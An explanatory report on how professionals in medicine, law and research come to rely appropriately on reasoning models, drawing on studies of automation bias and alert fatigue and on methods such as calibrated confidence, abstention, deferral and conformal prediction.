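# What Makes Reasoning Models Safe to Rely On in Medicine, Law and Scientific Research

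## How people rely on automated advice

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Hospitals, law firms and research groups now give these models to their professionals, who use them to work out a diagnosis, find precedents for a brief or analyse a dataset. The deployer is the organisation that provides the model to these professionals and is responsible for its use.

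Reasoning models are usually right, but their wrong answers can read as fluently as their right ones. The standard safeguard is to have a physician, lawyer or scientist review the output and take responsibility for it. This settles who is to blame for an error, but it protects the patient or client only if the reviewer catches the error. Decades of research on older kinds of automation give reasons to doubt that people do this well.

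The deployer wants appropriate reliance, where the professional accepts the model's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. Older writing on automation uses "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same pair, terms that *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) takes from Parasuraman and Riley. The standard applies to each answer separately, so someone who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time but will have over-relied on it in the other 10% of cases.

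### When a human check makes things worse

Suppose a model answers 100 cases and gets 90 right. The user accepts 85 of the right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 85 | 5 (under-reliance) | 90 |
| Model wrong | 7 (over-reliance) | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

If overriding a right answer makes it wrong and overriding a wrong one corrects it, the user and the model together make 12 errors, from 5 right answers the user overrode and 7 wrong answers the user accepted. The model alone makes 10, so the user's checking did net harm even though the user accepted 94% of the right answers.

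To improve on the model's accuracy, the user must correct more answers than they spoil. Write *c* for the model's accuracy, *r* for the share of wrong answers the user overrides and *s* for the share of right answers the user overrides. The pair beats the model alone only if (1 − *c*)*r* > *cs*, or *r*/*s* > *c*/(1 − *c*). At 90% accuracy, the user has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The user in the table overrides 30% of wrong answers and 5.6% of right ones, a ratio of about five. As the model becomes more accurate, the user has to be better at telling wrong answers from right ones to add anything, and at 99% accuracy the ratio must exceed 99.

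The table may overstate how much the user helps, because a user who overrides a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. It also counts all errors equally, though a deployer would gladly accept five new trivial errors to prevent three poisonings. If the professional working alone would have made 20 errors, making 12 with the AI is still a big improvement. That seems to be the usual pattern. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* summarises literature in which people working with an AI significantly outperformed people working alone in many experiments, but only rarely outperformed the AI alone.

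### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system when checking for themselves would have shown that it was wrong. It produces errors of commission, where people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also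 followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen.

The aided students still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided students. But someone who obeyed every prompt and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. Skitka's averages imply that the students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures and responded wrongly to about 5 of its 88 correct prompts, so their own checking improved their score by less than one event in a hundred. They did not overrate the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it had announced 94% of events.

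*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for prescribing software, where the stakes are higher. In the study, 120 senior medical students prescribed for nine fictional patients, and each patient's drug list contained one dangerous error. The students missed the error in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed the real error in 78% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64%. The program included a drug reference, and the instructions told students to double-check against it. Every faulty scenario combined a missing alert with a false one, so the study can't show whether students missed the real error because they trusted the lack of an alert or because the false alert distracted them. The students were also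 novices, and no real patients were at risk.

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) details a systematic review that Goddard also published that year with Roudsari and Wyatt. She pooled four healthcare experiments that compared people who saw erroneous computer output with people who did not. Those who saw it made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who did not, a relative risk of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Four studies is a small base, and one of them matches this comparison less closely because it compared computerised with handwritten drug orders. The other three concerned heart tracings.

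Many people who follow bad advice would have made the same mistake without it, so the share of wrong advice that people accept overstates how many mistakes the advice caused. Goddard prefers to count negative consultations, in which someone has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. In four studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The gains were usually larger. In one of these studies, clinicians went from 29% correct before consulting the system to 50% after, even though they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases.

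It is tempting to put all this down to laziness, and to prescribe training. Alberdi and colleagues argue that this is too simple. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found automation bias even among readers who said they mistrusted it. They describe several routes to a missed cancer:

- False prompts use up time and attention, so the reader never finishes searching the image.
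- The reader treats the absence of a prompt as evidence of health, although the designers meant prompts only as attention cues.
- The reader, knowing that prompts are coming, becomes less cautious about borderline features and waits for the software to raise them.

Telling people to be vigilant might help with some of these problems, but it won't recover the time they spent on false prompts. Lyell and colleagues note that attempts to counter automation bias, including training and reminders to verify, have had little success, and that people sometimes look at the contradicting information and still make the error. They add that more accurate automation tends to make the bias worse, so people become less able to spot failures as the required ratio described above rises.

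### Does expertise protect people?

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested practising physicians rather than students. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short history, and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI model and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

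When the advice was wrong, accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower among the radiologists and 38 points lower among the other physicians. Of the radiologists, 27.5% followed both pieces of wrong advice and 28.3% rejected both, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other physicians. The rest must have followed exactly one, so on average the radiologists followed about half of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 62%.

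The radiologists rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses. A deployer who surveys staff about their trust in AI may therefore learn little about how they will use it.

The published figures also allow a rough version of the table above. Radiologists were right in about 80% of cases. Accepting every suggestion would have been right in 75%, so their judgement improved accuracy. The other physicians were right in about 66% and would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The radiologists' advantage depends on how often the advice is wrong. They were roughly five times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, which improves accuracy when a quarter of the advice is wrong but would reduce it if only a tenth were.

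These numbers have limitations. The study was a 10-to-15-minute web exercise with eight cases, and most participants were early in their careers. Any disagreement with wrong advice counted as a correct diagnosis, whatever the physician proposed instead. No group worked without advice, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes would have happened anyway. Changes in technology don't make the results out of date, because the experiment used no AI and tested only how people responded to a written suggestion.

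The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with a starker result. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions from a purported AI that was right in the first 10 cases and wrong in 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones. *Black Box Warning* cites a study done outside the laboratory, on heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

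### Alert fatigue

Clinicians also often ignore computer warnings. Prescribing software interrupts them with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and they can usually override a warning with a click. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For interaction warnings alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%, while *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a rate of 79.8%.

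Clinicians who override a drug warning are not necessarily under-relying on it. Often the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble and the clinician is right to continue it. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share was at least 63% for allergy warnings but ranged from 0% to 95% for interaction warnings. Because the share varies so much, an override rate alone is very weak evidence about safety.

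Clinicians may dismiss important warnings along with pointless ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The first was desensitisation, in which people stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The second was cognitive overload, in which people receive too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones.

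The data favoured overload over desensitisation as the reason clinicians disregard alerts. For reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, and once they had overridden one, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. The case against desensitisation is weaker because it rests on only six newly introduced reminders. The whole study is also observational.

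Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one. They point out that clinicians may override a particular kind of warning because they misjudge its severity, in which case showing fewer alerts would not help.

### What might help

Automation bias and alert fatigue look like opposites, but they plausibly share a cause. People respond to the general run of a source's output more than to the case in front of them. They wave through a system that is usually right and dismiss one that is usually irrelevant. Both habits save time, and both fail on the exceptions. What a professional needs is something that differs between the model's right answers and its wrong ones, and that is visible at the moment of decision. There are four main candidates:

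- Calibrated probabilities: the model attaches a confidence to each answer, and answers given with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time.
- Abstention: the model withholds an answer that is likely to be unreliable and leaves the case to the professional.
- Traceable reasoning: the model shows the steps and sources behind its answer, so that the professional can check them.
- Detectable errors: when the model is wrong, a competent user with the time and tools at hand can find the mistake.

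The rival view is that workflow matters more than any of these. Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians normally look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. A tool that supplies a diagnosis at the outset may instead lead them to look for evidence that confirms it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study that found this bias in physicians who used a language model. If this view is right, a hospital should worry less about what the model displays than about whether its physicians commit to an opinion before they see the model's, and whether they have time to check the model's advice.

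## The case for calibrated probabilities

A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis gives antibiotics at once, even if something milder is more likely, because a missed case can kill and the drugs seldom do much harm. Many decisions in medicine, law and research likewise depend on how likely each possibility is and how bad each mistake would be, so an answer without probabilities isn't enough. People who favour calibrated probabilities want the model to supply the likelihoods and leave the professional to judge how serious the mistakes would be.

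### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that a patient has a disease with probability *p*. Treating someone who has it brings a benefit *B*, and treating someone who doesn't have it does harm *H*, both measured against not treating. Treatment is worthwhile on average if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It is low for a safe and effective treatment and high for a toxic one that helps only a little.

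If *H* is 1 and *B* is 4, the threshold is 20%. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having the disease, but only 10 of them have it. A doctor who trusts the figure treats all 100, expecting a net gain of 30 × 4 − 70 × 1 = 50 units. The actual result is 10 × 4 − 90 × 1 = −50. Given the true figure of 10%, the doctor would have treated nobody and lost nothing, so the wrong probability led to a loss of 50 units even though the doctor reasoned correctly from it. If the model had instead given 10% when the true rate was 30%, the doctor would have treated nobody and the patients would have missed a net gain of 50 units.

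A wrong probability does harm only if it falls on the opposite side of the decision threshold from the true one. If the threshold for treating a patient is below 60%, a model that gives 90% when the truth is 60% leads to the same treatment. But a general-purpose tool is used for many decisions with different thresholds, so its probabilities have to be roughly right across the whole range.

The same formula applies to checking a citation. Give a needless check a weight of 1 and an unchecked wrong citation a weight of *k*. The lawyer should skip the check only if the citation is right with probability above *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 83% if *k* is 5 and 91% if *k* is 10. Demir (2026) uses weights of this kind in *Commit or Abstain?*, a test of AI models on American case law, but knows of no empirical estimate of *k*. The value varies with the client and the court, so Demir thinks the lawyer or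 firm should set it rather than the vendor, and that calibrated probabilities let them do so. The best reason to prefer probabilities to a flat verdict is probably that a vendor can't know how much a mistake would harm each customer.

Professionals need calibrated probabilities for the alternatives as well as for the model's chosen answer, but most studies look only at the chosen answer. A model might be 70% confident that a patient's leg pain is a muscle strain, and that 70% might be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor still needs to know whether the chance of a blood clot is 25% or 1%. The case for calibrated probabilities also depends on whether professionals will act sensibly on the numbers, which only experiments with people can show.

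### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

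A model that gives 90% confidence to every answer and gets 75% right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

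The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

Calibration isn't enough. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions and get 160 right. Model A always states 80%, its average accuracy. Model B states 95% on 100 questions and gets 95 of them right, then states 65% on the other 100 and gets 65 right.

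| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but Model A gives the same probability for every answer, so the probability doesn't help users find the errors. Someone using Model B can concentrate on the answers marked 65%, which include 35 of the 40 errors.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use a similar trick as a baseline. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models they tested did worse than that.

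Poor discrimination is also harder to fix than poor calibration. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time, the deployer can relabel them as 70%. But if right and wrong answers have the same number, relabelling can't separate them. A deployer choosing between two models should usually care more about AUROC than ECE, provided it has the data to relabel, because appropriate reliance means rejecting the individual answers that are wrong.

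### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) told models to work out an answer, reason about how sure they were of it, and then pick one of ten bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". This works with any model and takes little compute. However, the stated figure is generated text and is not guaranteed to match the model's internal probabilities.

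A model's internal probabilities are a second source of confidence estimates. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, software can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. The results can differ greatly from the confidence the model states. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models medical questions from which they had removed the right option. A small Llama 3 model stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities implied 28%. Some vendors withhold token probabilities, and they are harder to use for free text because the same diagnosis can be worded in many ways.

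Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) collected ten responses per question, grouped them by the option chosen, and computed the entropy of the groups. Entropy is zero if all ten responses agree and rises as they spread across the options. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes about ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

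A developer can also train a probe, a small separate model that predicts whether the main model's answer is right. The developer runs the main model on questions with known answers, records its internal activations or its reasoning trace, and trains the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. Testoni and Calixto tried a crude version that used only the length of the trace, the number of questions in it and the number of times "Wait" appeared. They fitted a regression on 40% of their questions and tested it on the rest. For a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this gave an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.79 on common medical specialties, while the ten-response method gave 0.051 and 0.84. It's surprising that such simple counts do this well, though they were tried on only two models.

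Recalibration can correct scores from any of these methods. A hospital, for example, can run the model on several hundred of its own past cases, find how often answers at each confidence level were right, and display that percentage instead of the original score. The hospital needs cases where the correct answer is known, and establishing those answers can be expensive. The correction holds only for similar cases and the same version of the model, so the hospital has to recalibrate after an update.

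Retraining the model can reduce calibration error further. Demir fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 legal questions with known answers, more than most law firms have of their own. The fine-tuning cut the model's ECE from 0.504 to 0.023 and raised its accuracy from 44% to 75%.

### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Reasoning might improve calibration by exposing doubts, or worsen it by producing a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues found mostly improvement. They compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts of about the same size (32 billion parameters) on six sets of 1,000 questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Better accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. On one set of trivia questions, a reasoning model and its counterpart were right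 about equally often (73% and 72%), but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when the researchers removed behaviours such as backtracking and considering alternatives.

The count of 33 may be slightly off, because the published results list identical figures for two of the six reasoning models on every measure, which looks like a copying error. On the hardest questions outside mathematics, the reasoning models were less overconfident than their counterparts, but their confidence barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 to 0.59).

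*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of reasoning training on calibration depends on the type of question and the training method. It compared an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model with a version trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces and a third version given further reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). On graduate-level science questions, expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) fell from 0.411 to 0.217 and then to 0.174. On obscure factual questions, training on traces raised ECE from 0.623 to 0.702, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 0.624. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart on both kinds of question, so the harm to calibration may be limited to small models that learned to reason by imitation.

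Those comparisons are between different models or versions, but a deployer with one model must also decide whether to let it think for longer. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) argue in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that longer thinking harms calibration. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from UN climate reports and asked it to guess whether the scientists had assigned low, medium, high or very high confidence to each. Its average guess was 6% too high with no thinking and 21% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little thinking, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum budget.

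This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The experiment measured how well the model estimated the climate scientists' confidence, not how confident the model was in its own estimates. A model could overestimate the scientists' confidence and still assign low confidence to its estimates, so the result doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues.

More direct tests on newer models are mixed:

- ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so the benefit levelled off.
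- *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured confidence before and after models solved a problem. Solving it often improved calibration, but on logic questions Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.
- Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested GPT-6 Sol on medical questions with reasoning off and at its default level. ECE was almost the same on exam questions (0.145 without reasoning and 0.146 with it) and improved slightly on difficult diagnostic cases, from 0.097 to 0.084.

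Training models to reason seems to have improved their calibration in 2025, at least on problems that call for reasoning. But a hospital shouldn't expect better probabilities from a current model just by turning up the reasoning effort.

### Results in medicine and law

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of confidence estimation methods in high-stakes fields. The team collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. They then trained probes on 10,000 questions and tested them on about 52,000 from other datasets.

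Stated confidence did badly, with an ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603. The best discrimination came from a probe that used the text of the whole trace, but its AUROC was only 0.672. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe would assign higher confidence to the right one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. A variant that also used the trace's structure had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.148. More elaborate probes did no better than simple ones, and on one set of medical exam questions, nearly every method's confidence was barely related to its accuracy.

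These figures may be too pessimistic for a hospital or law firm using a current model. The models had between 4 and 33 billion parameters, and the researchers cut off each response at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. They also left out agreement among samples because it takes too much computation. They trained and tested the probes on different datasets, so the results are more relevant to a vendor's ready-made confidence score than to one that a deployer has fitted to its own cases.

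An average over all of medicine can also hide large differences between specialties. Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties and found that the most accurate model in a specialty was often not the best calibrated. In paediatrics, a DeepSeek-R1 model got 89% right but was less well calibrated than a Llama model that got 85% right. One biomedical model was the most accurate on questions about procedures and operations, but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had the best discrimination overall and some of the worst calibration. With only 145 questions in each common specialty, some of these differences will be noise. Still, a hospital that has checked a model's probabilities in cardiology has learned little about how well calibrated they will be in obstetrics.

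Calibration can also break down when a question has no good answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 500 ordinary medical exam questions. It was right 82.8% of the time with an average confidence of 80.9%, and its ECE was only 0.040. Adding warnings that clinical details might be missing changed very little. (The paper's abstract describes accuracy as falling as uncertainty increased, but GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time under the strongest warning.) They then replaced the right option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose this only 19% of the time, its average confidence fell only to 69%, and its ECE rose to 0.600.

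The test is a little unfair. Removing an option takes away no facts about the patient, so "insufficient information" isn't really true. A model that works out the right drug and can't find it in the list might reasonably pick the closest match. But that doesn't justify 69% confidence in the match, and in practice the diagnoses a doctor types in may not include the right one.

### Models released in the second half of 2026

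GPT-6 Sol shows a similar pattern. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested it on 1,373 medical exam questions. For some, the only right answer was "none of the above" or "I don't know or cannot answer". A hundred of the questions were about an organ that doesn't exist. The model's average confidence was 97.3%, but its accuracy was 82.7%. It got 237 questions wrong, and its confidence was at least 90% on 180 of those.

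Most of this overconfidence comes from the unanswerable questions. GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the answerable questions right. The published rates imply that about 148 of its 237 errors were on the 162 questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". It would probably have looked well calibrated on an exam with only answerable questions.

The model's confidence was more useful on 915 difficult diagnostic cases from medical journals. The model reported at least 90% confidence in 71% of its answers, and 91% of those were right. By subtraction, about 61% of the rest were right. A doctor could use that difference to decide which answers to check more closely. However, the cases were multiple-choice, and the model may have seen some in training.

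The same study tested Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Its developer trained it specifically for calibration. On the exam questions, Jev had a lower ECE than GPT-6 Sol (0.063 against 0.146). But each model was right about 94% of the time on the half of the questions where it was most confident, so Jev's better calibration didn't give a doctor more answers to rely on. On the diagnostic cases, Jev was right only 76% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more. These results support putting accuracy and discrimination ahead of calibration, though the researchers ran each model only once and describe their findings as preliminary.

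Current models can also be underconfident. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on specialist exam questions. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) has the widest recent comparison of developers. It asked models to identify who wrote anonymous texts, which has little to do with medicine or law, but the results show how much stated confidence varies among models doing the same task.

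| Model and task | Average confidence | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medical exam with unanswerable questions | 97.3% | 82.7% | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
| GPT-6 Sol, diagnostic cases | 90.8% | 82.4% | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
| GPT-6 Luna, rheumatology exam in English | 91.4% | 97.7% | *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* |
| Claude Fable 5.2, identifying authors | 17.5% | 27.0% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
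| Gemini 4 Carbon, identifying authors | 23.0% | 16.7% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, identifying authors | 43% | 5% | *Frontier models need only one text* |

Exam questions also differ from most professional work, where someone has to find the evidence first. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models questions about a set of invented financial documents. When irrelevant documents surrounded the useful ones, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 83% to 79%. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez works for a company in the field. If the result holds up, though, confidence figures would be least informative in the kind of document search that lawyers and analysts most want to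 delegate to a model.

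## The case for abstaining when unsure

People who favour abstention want the system, rather than the user, to judge which answers are likely to be right and to show only those. A lawyer who has forty citations to check in an afternoon won't stop to weigh a confidence percentage beside each one. If most of them are high, the lawyer will probably stop reading them, much as clinicians stop reading drug warnings. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey the methods for making models abstain. They object that ordinary models always make a prediction, even when it is likely to be wrong.

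If a model withholds a wrong answer, a clinician can't abandon a right answer for it. Showing the wrong answer with a low confidence score may not prevent that switch. But abstaining also withholds some right answers and leaves the professional with more work, so the case for it depends on how well the system chooses which answers to withhold.

### Chow's rule

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of passing the case to someone else. Answering costs *pE* on average, so the model should abstain if *pE* > *R*, or

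*p* > *R*/*E*.

If an error is 10 times as harmful as a referral, the model should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10%. An answer with a 5% chance of error does half as much harm on average as a referral, and one with a 30% chance does three times as much. *Learning with Rejection* points out that in medicine, abstaining may mean running some additional tests, which is often easier to accept than a wrong prediction.

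Chow's rule requires less than full calibration because the decision depends only on whether each probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a referral that is a fifth as bad as an error. The model should then answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

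A hospital may not be able to put a number on how bad an error is. It could instead cap the error rate and have the model answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases the model answers and minimize errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that both aims lead to the same strategy as assigning that number. A hospital with enough specialists to review 200 cases a day can therefore set the threshold for abstaining based on that capacity.

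The drawback is that one threshold has to serve everyone. A doctor deciding which cheap test to order first would welcome an answer that is 85% likely to be right, but a 90% threshold withholds it. Deployers can set different thresholds for different tasks, but only for tasks they foresee.

### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw a risk-coverage curve, researchers rank the answers by confidence, withhold the least confident ones a few at a time, and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage.

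Suppose a model receives 1,000 queries and would get 100 wrong. If it withholds 200 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones, it gives 800 answers, of which 40 are wrong. Its error rate is then 5% at 80% coverage. The last column uses the penalties from the example above, 10 for an error and 1 for a referral.

| | Answers given | Errors among them | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
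| Withhold 200 at random | 800 | 80 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Withhold 200, including 60 errors | 800 | 40 | 5% | 600 |
| Withhold exactly the 100 errors | 900 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and 200 answers are withheld. If they are chosen at random, the error rate stays at 10% and professionals have 200 more cases to handle. Withholding lowers the error rate only if the model's confidence scores help separate wrong answers from right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 60 errors in the 200 withheld answers, which would cut the error rate to 5%, takes an AUROC of about 0.81. Some methods have reached that on common medical specialties. The best probe in the large comparison by Khanmohammadi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.672, which would catch about 39 errors and leave an error rate of about 7.6%.

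The 40 errors that remain are also the hardest to catch, since the model was confident about them. At 95% accuracy, a user's overrides reduce errors only if the user is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. So abstention helps mainly by directing the professional's attention to the 200 withheld cases. To test how well professionals handle such cases, researchers have told clinicians that an AI had abstained.

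### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to each referral, but the person who receives the case can also be wrong. Suppose an error has a loss of 10, a referral itself has a loss of 1, and the model has a 20% chance of error on each of two cases. Answering either one has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The first case is a rash, and the dermatologist who would see it is wrong 5% of the time. Referring it has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, so the model should refer it. The second is an unusual heart tracing, and the doctor on duty misreads 30% of these. Referring it has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the model should answer.

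Learning-to-defer methods estimate how likely the model and the person are to err on each case, and send the case to whichever is likely to do better. The deployer needs records of how its professionals decided similar cases and what the right answers were, and must update the estimates as staff come and go. Few hospitals or law firms keep such records, so learning to defer is probably harder to set up than simple abstention.

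When a model defers a case to a person, that person usually gets no help with it. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, propose also giving the person the model's tentative view, with the main reason for it and the main reason against it. In their pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers judged the 30 spinal MRI reports about which a small language model was least certain. Participants gave their own answer first, which should reduce the model's influence, and saw its reasoning only if their answer differed from the model's. But the model is least reliable on these cases, so sharing its view gives up some of the protection that abstaining provides. And if the person and the model make the same mistake, the person sees no reasoning that might correct it.

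### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a halfway house between answering and abstaining. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. A common version works as follows:

1. The deployer runs the model on a set of calibration cases with known answers and records the probability the model gave to each right answer.
2. It finds the cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach or exceed.
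3. For each new case, it returns every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off for showing a diagnosis is 15%. If the model gives a patient's leg pain a 70% chance of being a muscle strain and a 25% chance of being a blood clot, the doctor sees both. If the chance of a clot is 1%, the doctor sees only the strain. A single diagnosis works as an answer, and a longer list shows the doctor what the model couldn't rule out.

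The guarantee is

P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *C*(*x*) is the set returned for case *x*, *y* is the right answer and *α* is the error rate that the deployer chose, here 10%. It holds for any model, however badly calibrated, though a poor model will return large sets. The one assumption is exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the calibration cases and the new cases is equally probable. In practice, the new cases have to resemble the calibration cases.

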